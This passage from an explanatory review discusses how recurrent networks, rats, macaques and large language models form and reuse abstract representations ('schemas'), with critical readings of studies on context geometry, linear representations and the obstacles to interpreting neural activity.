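The shared activity is abstract in the sense that it doesn't depend on the pictures. It is less of a discovery than the representation of context in the monkeys, because the outputs learn to produce the same timing and the same two responses in every task, which makes some shared activity inevitable. But training didn't require so few dimensions to account for so much of the activity, including during the delay, when the network produces no response.

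### How new pictures distort the schema

A new picture does not simply slot into this shared activity. At every moment, the current activity, the input and the weights determine where the activity goes next. Goudar and colleagues compared the path that the activity follows before the network has learned a problem with the path it follows afterwards. From one moment to the next, the difference between the two paths changes by

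effect of the old weights + effect of the weight changes

The first term arises because the old weights push the activity differently once the activity is at a different point. Goudar and colleagues split each term into a part in the direction of the total change and a part at right angles to it. Suppose the old weights contribute (3, 2) and the weight changes contribute (0.5, −2), for a total of (3.5, 0). The old weights then produce 3 of the 3.5 units of movement in the total direction, but they also push the activity sideways by 2, and the weight changes mainly cancel this sideways push.

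The measurements showed the same pattern. The exact cancellation, which the paper presents as a finding, follows from the definition, because any parts of the two contributions at right angles to their sum must cancel. The relative sizes had to be measured. The old weights produce most of the movement towards the correct response, while the weight changes mostly cancel the distortion. Different problems also distort the activity in different directions, so no single correction would work for all of them.

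Both effects are small at any one moment, but they add up over the two seconds of a trial. Small weight changes, which take few trials to learn, can therefore correct the network's answers. In one network, the size of the changes to the recurrent weights explained 70% of the variation in how many trials it took to learn a problem.

The corrections also shrink as the network solves more problems. Goudar and colleagues added up the effects of all earlier weight changes on each later problem and found that, together, the changes had already cancelled part of the distortion that the new pictures would otherwise have caused. Some problems made later corrections larger, but more made them smaller. The shared activity thus became less sensitive to new pictures, which is how Goudar and colleagues explain the gradual speed-up.

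### Does reuse cause the speed-up?

To test this, Goudar and colleagues trained networks on one problem, then changed the output weights so that the output units received input from the stimulus subspace instead of the decision subspace. These weights stayed fixed, so the networks had to form new decision activity before they could respond correctly. The networks learned the second problem as slowly as untrained networks learn their first.

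Two controls rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. In one, Goudar and colleagues fixed the output weights without altering them first. In the other, they rearranged only the connections between the outputs and the stimulus subspace. The networks in both controls learned the second problem much faster than the first. In a separate experiment, training on a problem with two pictures and two responses also sped up learning on a problem with three of each, and the network again reused its earlier decision activity.

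The intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it mainly concerns the step from the first problem to the second. Cutting the outputs off from the decision subspace also removes the ability to keep still and respond on time, the skill that led Goudar and colleagues to leave the first problem out of their learning curve. The test therefore shows that the drop from thousands of trials to hundreds depends on reuse. The explanation for the slower decline from hundreds to about 20 relies on measurements of the weight changes.

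The comparison with animals concerns only behaviour. Goudar and colleagues cite earlier work in which well-trained macaques learned new associations within 15 to 20 trials, close to the network's minimum. They also cite unpublished data in which monkeys' learning times fell exponentially over a series of problems. The match in the number of trials may be partly a coincidence, since a network's learning speed depends on settings such as the size of each weight change. The learning signals also differ, because a monkey learns from rewards while the network's learning rule uses the correct output at nearly every moment of the trial.

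### Built-in parts and a schema that arises

The two studies support different claims. Ito and colleagues knew which 12 rules made up the task and designed exercises to teach most of them directly. They showed that a network that has learned suitable parts can recombine them, sometimes without any training on the full task. They did not show that a network would find those parts by itself, although results from the network trained on 60 combinations without pretraining suggest that a network can learn to recombine rules that are already separate in its input.

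Goudar and colleagues' network formed its schema because it solved one problem after another. The researchers gave it no exercises or labels for the structure that the problems share, but they did choose a series in which every problem had the same timing and the same two responses. They also tested a different benefit, since the schema only speeds up learning. The network still has to learn every new pair of pictures, because nothing about a random picture reveals the right response. In ordinary life, problems rarely come in such a uniform series, and a learner must also work out which schema applies.

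### Rats converge on a common code

Recordings from animals that solve a series of problems can show whether brains reuse activity in the same way. *Evolving schema representations in orbitofrontal ensembles during learning* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of nine rats. In each trial, a rat smelled an odour and decided whether to go to a well for a possible drink of sugar water. Sixteen odours formed four sequences of six trials. Most odours always signalled the same outcome, but at two positions in two of the sequences, the same odour led to a drink in one sequence and not in the other, so the rat had to remember which sequence it was in.

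The rats learned five problems with this structure, each with 16 new odours, and spent 15 to 23 days on each. They started a trial sooner when they expected more reward in it and in the trials to come, and this pattern developed faster in later problems. The correlation between their waiting times on the first and last days of a problem rose from 0.17 in the first problem to 0.77 in the fifth.

The electrodes recorded different neurons in different problems, so a decoder fitted to one problem could not be applied directly to the next. Zhou and colleagues therefore used canonical correlation analysis, which takes two sets of recordings and finds a weighted sum of the activity in each so that the two sums are as correlated as possible. They then found further pairs of sums in the same way. The first three pairs corresponded to recognizable features of the task. The table gives the correlation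 within each of these pairs in one of 500 repetitions of the analysis.

| Feature that the pair came to follow | Between problems, day 1 | Between problems, day 15 | Between groups of rats, day 1 | Between groups of rats, day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trial is rewarded | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Whether the sequences share the odour | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Alternating positions in the sequence | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

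The signal for reward was already similar on the first day, as expected, since the rats knew how to collect rewards. The other two features are specific to this task, so the growth in their correlations is better evidence of a schema. After the alignment, a decoder fitted to some problems could also identify trial types in others, and its accuracy improved as the rats learned. When Zhou and colleagues scrambled the order of the trial types separately in each problem, this ability largely disappeared.

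The common code also lost detail. Over successive problems, the decoder became worse at telling apart trials at the same early position, where the odours differed but the rats had no reason to behave differently, and better at telling them apart where the rats had to remember the sequence. Overall, the activity came to vary along fewer dimensions, and did so faster in later problems.

This is a weaker kind of generalization than the kind that cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures. Canonical correlation analysis fits new weights to each set of recordings, so it can show that activity is arranged similarly across problems and rats, but not that the same neurons play the same roles. Zhou and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlative, and more efficient movements may explain part of the change.

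Two other studies suggest limits to reuse. *Hippocampal output suppresses orbitofrontal cortex schema cell formation* studied eight rats performing two odour sequences with similar reward structures, and its title states the main result. This would fit the mouse recordings of Samborska and colleagues, in which the hippocampus tied events to the details of one problem. *Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex* followed mice for eight weeks as they learned a single task that combined smell and spatial memory. Most task-related activity appeared only once the mice had become proficient, and the study concludes that the general representation mostly forms from scratch. This is compatible with reuse, since Goudar and colleagues' network also had nothing to reuse in its first problem.

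### Training in stages

Rats can't learn Zhou and colleagues' task all at once. Trainers first teach them to tell odours apart and then build up the sequences, a method called shaping. Chu, Hong and colleagues trained recurrent networks in three stages modelled on this method in *Shaping Sequence Attractor Schema in Recurrent Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025). The networks first learned which of 16 separate odours predicted a reward, then learned sequences made of those odours, and finally learned a series of problems with the same structure but new odours. As in Goudar and colleagues' experiment, the networks needed fewer trials to learn later problems, although the training objective did not reward fast learning.

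Chu and colleagues explain the schema in terms of attractors, which are patterns of activity that a network returns to after a small disturbance. After the first stage, the network had 16 attractors, one per odour. In the second stage, these moved and became linked, so activity passed through six attractors in order during each sequence. In the third stage, the paths for the three sequences with similar rewards and transitions merged into one. The fourth sequence, in which the rewards come in a different order, kept its own path. To learn a new odour, the network then only has to connect it to a point on an existing path.

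Chu and colleagues compared the networks with the rats by measuring how far apart the activity was for every pair of the 24 trial types. In shaped networks, which trained on single odours before the full sequences, these distances had a correlation above 0.9 with those in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex. The correlation was markedly lower in networks that trained on the full sequences from the start. Shaping also reduced the total number of trials needed to learn the sequences, even counting the single-odour stage.

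Shaping lies between the two approaches to training described earlier. As in Ito and colleagues' pretraining, the researchers choose simple exercises and their order, and in the first stage the network must name each odour. But the merged path arises from solving several problems with the same structure, as the schema does in Goudar and colleagues' network, and no exercise teaches it. Networks with different dynamics can produce similar distances, so a high correlation between distances does not show that rats use attractors.

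### Keeping the schema apart from what is new

A learner that reuses old activity must also represent new pictures or odours without disturbing the old activity. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, tested Goudar and colleagues' solution in three macaques' dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps plan movements. In each session, a monkey learned which of two buttons went with each picture in a new pair, A. It then learned one or two more pairs and returned to A. Finally, two of the monkeys had to learn A with the buttons reversed.

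The monkey needed fewer trials to learn the later pairs than to learn A, and more to learn the reversal. A decoder fitted to identify the chosen button from activity during A also worked for the later pairs. But a decoder for the pictures, fitted while the monkey learned the new pairs, fell to chance when the monkey returned to A, even though the pictures were the same. So the area kept a stable code for the decision but not for the pictures. These decoders were nonlinear, so their success is not evidence of an abstract format in the strict sense.

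Tian and colleagues then separated the activity into a decision subspace and a stimulus subspace and measured the angle between them. The angle was closer to 90 degrees than in data with shuffled labels, and it averaged 81 degrees in one session. A one-unit change along a stimulus direction at that angle would shift the decision signal by only about 0.16 units (the cosine of 81 degrees). New pictures can therefore change the activity a lot without affecting the decision much.

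In two monkeys, problems took fewer trials to learn when the decision activity was more similar to that for A, and this similarity explained nearly half of the variation in the number of trials. But each of these analyses has only nine points, three of which come from the reversal. The reversal was both slow to learn and least similar to A, so it may account for much of the relationship. It also always came last in the session, when the monkeys may have been tired, and the old associations could have slowed learning regardless of any change in the decision code.

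After the reversal, the monkeys pressed the same two buttons as before, yet the decision activity did not carry over. Tian and colleagues infer that this activity represents decisions rather than movements. However, a fully general code for "choose the upper button" should also survive a reversal. The code seems to be abstract enough to apply to new pictures but not to a reversed rule.

### When the new rule conflicts with the old one

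A schema that makes similar problems easier might make conflicting ones harder. Maor, Atwell and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex*, trained five rats on two rules with the same eight odours. Under the first rule, a response earned a reward only if the odour differed from the one before. Under the second, only responses to four of the odours earned a reward, regardless of the previous odour.

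The rats took nine or ten sessions to learn the first rule, but reached 80% correct within one session when eight new odours replaced the old ones. CCGP for the rule rose from 0.59 to 0.96 over the initial training, so by the end a decoder fitted to some odours worked almost perfectly on others. On its own, this rise could reflect the expectation of a reward, as in Wójcik and colleagues' first experiment.

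The change of rule makes that explanation less likely. CCGP for the second rule rose to 0.97, but CCGP for the first rule stayed between 0.61 and 0.82, even though that rule no longer predicted rewards. In four rats that had learned only the second rule, CCGP for the first rule stayed near chance. With learning, the coding directions for the two rules also became closer to perpendicular, much like the decision and stimulus subspaces in the macaques.

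At first, the old rule interfered, and the rats made more errors on trials where it would have predicted a reward. In later sessions, a clearer code for the old rule was associated with better performance under the new one. Maor and colleagues conclude that keeping the old schema separate helps the rat learn the new one. But rats that had learned both rules were no more accurate on the second than rats that had learned only the second. The benefit therefore appears only in comparisons among rats and sessions with the old schema.

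Maor and colleagues also temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of other rats while they learned the first rule, and these rats later had more difficulty learning the second. This is causal evidence that activity in the area during early learning matters for later learning. But silencing a whole region affects everything it does, so the deficit can't be attributed to the abstract code alone. A closer match to Goudar and colleagues' test would leave the region working and block only the animal's use of the shared directions. They suggest doing this with a brain-computer interface, in which an animal controls a device through its recorded brain activity and the researcher chooses which directions of that activity affect the device.

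## Do large language models form abstract representations and use them?

Researchers design the training of small networks around particular variables, but a large language model learns to predict text and has to pick up any general rule or context from that text. In an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can read and change the activity of every unit, so they can test whether the model uses a variable as well as whether they can decode it.

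### Concepts as directions

The claim that networks code concepts as directions is older than today's language models. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined the list of numbers that a small language model had learned for each word. Starting from the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point very close to "queen". Rearranged, this means

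queen − king ≈ woman − man

The four words combine two variables, gender and royalty. If the relation held exactly, the words would form a parallelogram, and the parallelism score (PS) for gender would be 1. Real models fall well short of this. For example, the average cosine for Gemma 4's translation pairs was about 0.2.

The general claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples refute the strong version. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and others arrange the numbers in addition problems in a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because one good example is enough to support it.

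The evidence also depends on which tests and labels researchers use. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In a network trained on records of Othello games, linear decoders could tell black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

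*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that "linear" covers several different claims, and evidence for one need not support another. One claim is that a concept corresponds to a constant offset between activity patterns, such as those for "king" and "queen". Another is that a linear decoder can read the concept from the activity. A third is that the whole activity pattern is a sum of many concept directions.

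For example, suppose a concept shifts the activity of two units by (1, 1), and a decoder reads it with the weights (1, 1). If we multiply the first unit's activity by 10 and divide all later weights on it by 10, the network's outputs stay the same. The offset becomes (10, 1) and the decoder's weights become (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine has dropped from 1 to about 0.2. Angles are therefore meaningful only where the architecture doesn't allow such changes. Yao and colleagues show that parts of the attention mechanism allow them. Rescaling there doesn't change the activity passed from layer to layer, where most studies measure directions.

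### The reversal task as text

In June 2026, Zeng and Wang tested whether language models represent a variable that no single word reveals. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* adapts the reversal task from the monkey and patient studies to text. Each session used four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", in place of the pictures. The responses were "left" and "right", a correct response earned $25 or $5, and the hidden context switched every 15 to 32 trials.

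Each completed trial was recorded as one line of text with the word, the response and the outcome. An open model received all the lines so far, followed by the next word. Its answer was whichever of "left" and "right" it assigned the higher probability.

To test for inference, Zeng and Wang measured accuracy on the first different word after the trial that revealed a switch. They counted a session as showing inference if this accuracy was significantly above 50% across all its switches. A session with 12 switches needs at least 10 correct answers to qualify.

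They analysed 41 sessions from people, 27 from proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 328 from 11 open models of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models showed inference much less often than people. Open models showed it in 16.2% of sessions, and proprietary models in a larger share. The share rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of the number of weights was 0.83.

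In sessions with inference, accuracy was near zero on the first trial after a switch. On the next trial, it recovered to over 90% for people and about 80% for models. This similarity is weak evidence that people and models work alike, because Zeng and Wang selected those sessions because they showed this recovery.

The experiment probably exaggerates the gap between people and models. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of 58 people for scoring below 80% overall, while models only had to be reliably above chance just before the switches. A person who relearned each word separately would make about four errors in an average block of 23 or 24 trials and score about 83% at best, so the cutoff may have removed many of the people who relearned the words this way instead of inferring the changes.

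The feedback also differed. People saw the outcome of their own choices, while the models, according to the paper's methods section, saw the correct response and its reward on every line, whatever they had answered. For a model, "inference after one error" therefore means inference after one example that contradicts the earlier ones.

The rates of inference are also out of date, because the open models were released in 2024 and the proprietary ones in 2025, and later models have surpassed them all. No independent replication on these or newer models seems to have appeared by December 2026.

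### Context geometry with and without inference

Zeng and Wang measured the open models' activity just before and just after the new word. They combined all the intermediate layers, kept only correct trials and sorted these into eight conditions by context, response and reward. These conditions give the same 35 dichotomies as in the monkey study. The table shows the results for context.

| Measure | Before the word, no inference | Before the word, inference | After the word, no inference | After the word, inference |
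|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| PS | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.468 | 0.549 |

All three measures are significantly higher in sessions with inference, at both moments. The format also weakens once the word arrives, as it did in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared. When Zeng and Wang removed the directions that encoded the word, the response and the reward, CCGP and PS for context partly recovered. The context code therefore seems to persist, mixed with activity related to the decision.

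More surprisingly, CCGP was high (0.884) before the word appeared in sessions without inference, so an abstract format for context is not enough for inference. But most of the trials come well after a switch, when many lines of text indicate the same context. The averages therefore don't show whether the model had already updated the context just after a switch, when inference requires it.

The differences were mostly in the later layers. After the word appeared, decoding accuracy in the last third of the layers was 88.1% in sessions with inference and 70.1% in sessions without it, and CCGP was 0.155 higher in the sessions with inference. In the middle third, decoding accuracy was about 71% in both kinds of session.

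A second analysis tested whether a context decoder fitted to some words also worked for others. In the middle layers, its accuracy on the other words (CCGP) also differed, at least before the new word, at 0.810 with inference and 0.751 without. In the highest layers after the word, CCGP was 0.916 with inference and 0.814 without. The word could be decoded with about 99% accuracy at every depth, with or without inference.

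Sorting the sessions by behaviour before comparing their geometry is a problem because the two groups contain different mixtures of models. Suppose a small model has a CCGP of 0.5 in all 30 of its sessions and infers in one of them, while a large model has a CCGP of 0.7 in all 30 of its sessions and infers in 15. Within each model, inference makes no difference to CCGP. But CCGP averages 0.69 over the 16 sessions with inference and 0.57 over the other 44, and this difference of 0.12 is larger than the 0.09 in the table.

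Larger models inferred more often, and decoding accuracy for context rose significantly with size. CCGP also rose, but not significantly. Comparing sessions within each model would remove the effect of model size. Zeng and Wang report that, in sessions with inference, the context geometry was weaker on error trials, especially in PS. Differences in model size are less likely to explain that result.

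CCGP may also be too high in both groups. Trials from the same block share most of their preceding text, and the procedure holds out conditions but not whole blocks. A decoder might therefore succeed partly by using features specific to blocks in its training data.

Zeng and Wang compare the geometry with that of the human hippocampus, but they don't report results for untrained models. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, shows why such a baseline matters. Parra trained 25 small models on English stories or computer code and used their activity to predict brain activity in people reading sentences. In one set of recordings, the predictions had an average correlation with the data of 0.122 for models trained on stories, 0.069 for models trained on code, and 0.064 for models with random weights. The match with the brain also didn't track the code's level of abstraction, which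 ranged from Python down to machine code. An untrained model might also show some context geometry in the reversal task, simply because its input includes the recent trials.

### Two ways of changing the geometry

Zeng and Wang then trained the open models further in two ways, changing only a small set of added weights. The first was ordinary next-word training on new sessions of the task that used different nonsense words. The model learned to predict responses and outcomes, except on the trial that revealed a switch.

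The second kind of training, which they call GeoStruct, had no language objective at all. The eight conditions give four coding directions each for context, response and reward, and training minimized roughly

sum over the three variables of the average of (1 − cosine between two of its coding directions)

This pushes the PS of all three variables towards 1.

| Measure | Original models | Trained on task sequences | Trained towards the geometry |
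|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with inference | 16.2% | 76.1% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on the first different word after a switch | 45% | 77% | 63% |

Training on task sequences also raised PS for context from 0.481 to 0.638 and CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666. Chance for CCGP is 0.5, so its margin above chance nearly doubled. The training text never named the context, so the result agrees with the earlier finding that learning a suitable task can make a hidden variable abstract. It doesn't show that the geometry caused the inference, because the training directly rewarded correct answers after a switch and could have improved both.

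GeoStruct is closer to a causal test because it changes the geometry first. It made inference 2.7 times as common, and its effect was larger in higher layers. Accuracy on the first different word rose by 5 percentage points when GeoStruct was applied only to the lower layers, which was not statistically significant, compared with 17 points for the middle layers and 21 for the higher layers. This pattern matches where the context geometry appeared in the original models.

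However, GeoStruct requires the true context and the correct response on each trial to sort the activity into conditions. Making the difference between "left" and "right" consistent also trains the model to represent the correct answer just before it responds. The improvement could come from that information rather than from the abstract format of context. A good control would use the same labels to make context and response readable without making their coding directions parallel. Training on the context term alone would also help distinguish these explanations.

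GeoStruct may also have side effects. It has no language objective, so nothing in the training protects the model's other abilities, and Zeng and Wang report results only for the reversal task. The two interventions make it plausible that the geometry contributes to inference, but they don't isolate its contribution.

### Changing a variable in an unmodified model

Researchers can change a model's activity while it runs instead of retraining it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama3-70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the model two examples of a pattern of arbitrary words, either ABA ("cat dog cat") or ABB ("cat dog dog"), and had it complete a third. It was right 95% of the time.

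Yang, Campbell and colleagues tested whether the model represented the roles A and B separately from the words. They compared texts such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", which plays role A in the first and role B in the second. At that position, they copied the activity of attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier in the text, from one text to the other. Copying the activity of some early heads shifted the model's preference towards the answer required by the other text's rule. This would have had no effect if the heads carried only the word.

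Further tests suggested that early heads convert words into roles, middle heads predict the next role, and late heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example. The roles are hidden variables, like the monkeys' context, because no single word reveals them.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what kind of training produces such roles. They trained small transformers from scratch on similar problems. To change a role, they first averaged the activity at the third word over many ABA texts and, separately, over many ABB texts. In a new text, they then subtracted one average from the activity at that word and added the other. The flip rate is the share of texts in which the model then gave the other rule's answer.

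| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, two rules | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 words, ten rules | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 or more words, two rules | close to 100% |
| Every word always in the same role | near 0% |
| Every word in either role | 98% |

Varied data therefore seem to have a similar effect to the one multiple tasks had in Johnston and Fusi's networks. The architecture mattered much less than the data. When Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling roles, flip rates stayed at about 90% or more. Even plain networks without attention showed the same signs of abstract roles.

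The model with 100 words and two rules solved new problems correctly even though its flip rate was 5%. A model can therefore perform well using a representation that isn't abstract in this sense. When Li and Webb trained such models for much longer, the flip rate rose sharply, long after accuracy had levelled off.

This is stronger evidence than GeoStruct provides that models use abstract representations, because the weights stay fixed and a shift averaged over other texts changes the answer. The test is close to a causal version of CCGP. But the evidence comes from one very simple kind of problem, and the most detailed tests used small models built for that problem.

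Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, show that models can also learn to separate unlabeled variables through next-word prediction. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running at once, combining the five outputs into one of 432 symbols at each step. Nothing in the symbols indicated that there were five parts. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained transformers used about ten dimensions, although they had room for far more, and represented each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others.

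When the processes were not fully independent, separating them lost information and made predictions worse. The transformers still separated them early in training and added dimensions only later. This suggests a bias towards representing variables separately, at least in small transformers on artificial data. However, the hidden processes did affect the next symbol, so the networks were still representing something relevant to their objective.

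### Variables that models represent but fail to use

Decoders also transfer widely in models trained on ordinary text. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), decoders trained on sentences with one kind of grammatical error often detected other kinds, especially in larger models, though less accurately. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a decoder trained on English sentences also worked to some extent in other languages. The decoder's scores generally matched grammaticality better than the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences.

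*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a decoder learned to read the direction of cause and effect from Qwen2.5-7B's activity on questions about real things. The decoder scored between 0.844 and 0.913 on questions about nonsense words, but the model's own yes-or-no answers did not reflect what the decoder could read.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, studied such a gap for a structure that exists only in the text. They placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave open models a long random walk between neighbouring words. As the text grew longer, the distances between the models' activity patterns for the words came to match the distances on the grid. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", and tested whether they could apply it to another word.

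The models mostly failed, reaching about 40% even on the easier grid of 16 words. When the text listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The grid also became less clear in the models' activity when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule. Lepori and colleagues found that the best models available then, which write out their reasoning before answering, succeeded some of the time.

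The relation between geometry and performance also varies by task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how straight a path Gemma 2's activity follows from one word to the next. When the model had to predict neighbouring words on a hidden grid, the path became straighter as its predictions improved. In tasks with a few worked examples followed by a question, straightness didn't track the model's success. Straightness is a different measure from CCGP and PS, but the finding is a reason not to assume that Zeng and Wang's result holds for other kinds of reasoning.

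Even when a model has an abstract representation and gives the right answer, the answer may not depend on that representation. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested relations such as "opposite of" in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They presented each relation as open questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. They ranked the attention heads by how much each head's activity changed the answer, and separately by how consistently it represented the relation across formats. The top five heads in the two rankings did not overlap in any of the models.

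The two sets of heads have different effects when their activity is added to the model. In one example, Llama 3.1 had to respond to "salty" after a text that mixed opposites with French translations, and it gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. Adding activity from the heads that drive answers raised this by 56 percentage points when the activity came from open English questions, but mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket when it came from multiple-choice questions. Adding activity from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whatever the format. The abstract code can therefore influence answers, but the heads that normally produce them seem to use a code tied to the format.

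Finally, what a direction represents can change within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a decoder to tell true from false answers to general questions in Gemma 3. They included texts in which the model had been told to answer everything with the opposite, so that the decoder would follow truth rather than just the expected answer. Its classifications still reversed during some role-play conversations. After a conversation about the model's consciousness, for example, it classified false answers about that topic as true and true ones as false, while its classifications for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

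The reversal also occurred when Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation that another model had written. Adding the same direction to the model's activity had very different effects at different points in a conversation. The code for truth was abstract across general questions but not across conversations. Testing only isolated questions would not have revealed this limit.

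## Why is abstraction hard to find in neural activity?

Lampinen and colleagues noticed the reversal because they knew which variable to look for and could fit a decoder to true and false answers. Researchers who don't know what a network or a brain represents have a much harder task. Some of their difficulties arise in explaining any trained network, and others are specific to abstraction.

### Four obstacles from 2020

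*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) surveys the general difficulties of interpreting these networks. It takes interpretability to mean how well people can understand and reason about a model. People may grasp the whole model at once, as with a linear classifier (simulatability). They may know what each part does, as in a decision tree, where each branching point tests one condition (decomposability). Or they may understand how training arrives at the finished model (algorithmic transparency). Looking for abstract variables is mostly an attempt at decomposition, but the parts are directions in population activity rather than single units.

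The survey divides the field into "post-hoc" methods, which explain a network after training, and "ad-hoc" methods, which build a network that people can interpret. A post-hoc method doesn't affect the network's accuracy, but its explanation is never completely faithful, since a completely faithful one would be the network itself. One ad-hoc network judges whether lung nodules are malignant. One of its modules has to predict named features, such as how round the nodule is, and another uses those predictions in its judgement. Because the designers built these variables in, they are easy to find, but they can't show what a network would have represented by itself. Research on emergent abstraction therefore has to rely on post-hoc methods.

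Fan and colleagues name four obstacles to interpretation, and all of them remain in 2026, though they have changed.

People often don't understand the problem that the network solves. Fan and colleagues fed a network 100,000 digits of a pseudo-random sequence, and it predicted the next digit better than chance, using a regularity that even experts know little about. AI now does part of the interpreting: in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on single neurons in the open language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each one in words. Using only a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This saves people a lot of work, but a short description works best for variables that people already have words for.

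Companies also have reasons to keep their models secret, since secrecy protects their profits and makes copying harder. Reliable explanations are expensive to produce, and outside researchers still can't inspect the strongest models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the findings on Qwen's neurons apply to non-public architectures, though some probably do. Researchers inside a company can study its models directly, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They also published versions of their tool for open models.

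Real data are messy. A project to predict failures in an electricity grid had to combine text documents, accounts going back to the 1890s and reports of manhole inspections. Data also have many dimensions. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 input values, and a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432. With language models, the explanation of a neuron can change with the text dataset used. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list this among the reasons why researchers gave up on explaining single neurons.

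The last obstacle is the complexity of the algorithm. Fan and colleagues described networks with hundreds of millions of weights or more, and some open models now have trillions. Nonlinear operations also make a network harder to follow, but they can't be the whole problem, because decision trees are nonlinear too and can be easy to follow. Feedback adds further difficulty. Even simple recurrent networks can be chaotic, which means that a tiny change in the input leads to a very different result.

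Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to understand whole networks (Smith et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025; Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Lindsey's reasons include an urgent need for interpretability in current safety work, so the change doesn't prove that full understanding is impossible. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that interpretability methods need both conceptual and practical improvement.

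### What a single unit can hide

Mixed selectivity is itself an obstacle. Suppose one neuron's activity is c + v and another's is c − v, where c is the context and v the value, each +1 or −1. The first neuron's activity is 2 when c and v are both +1, −2 when both are −1, and 0 in the other two conditions. Those two conditions have different contexts, so an activity of 0 gives no information about the context. Adding the two neurons' activities gives 2c, which identifies the context in every condition.

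Even a careful description of each neuron may not be enough to find abstraction, because transfer depends on how the neurons' responses combine. Suppose a change of context raises the firing rate of each of two neurons by 3 pulses per second on either rewarded or unrewarded trials, and by 1 on the others. If both neurons change more on rewarded trials, the coding directions for context are (3, 3) on rewarded trials and (1, 1) on unrewarded trials, which are parallel. If one neuron changes more on rewarded trials and the other on unrewarded trials, the directions are (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine of only 0.6. Each neuron mixes context and value to the same degree in both cases. Bernardi and colleagues make this point in general terms, and add that in many situations single neurons appear to respond to a simple sum of variables, which makes it easy to miss the interactions that matter in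 the population.

Studying only the clearly tuned units doesn't solve the problem. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019) reviews experiments that removed units from image networks one at a time. How selective a unit was for one class of image had little to do with how much overall accuracy fell without it. The correlation between selectivity and the largest fall in accuracy for any single class was also only about 0.22.

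In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In late 2026, several groups argued that single neurons in language models reveal far more than that result suggested. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Tigges and colleagues report a similar result for most of the neurons they studied. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are separate networks that rewrite the activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

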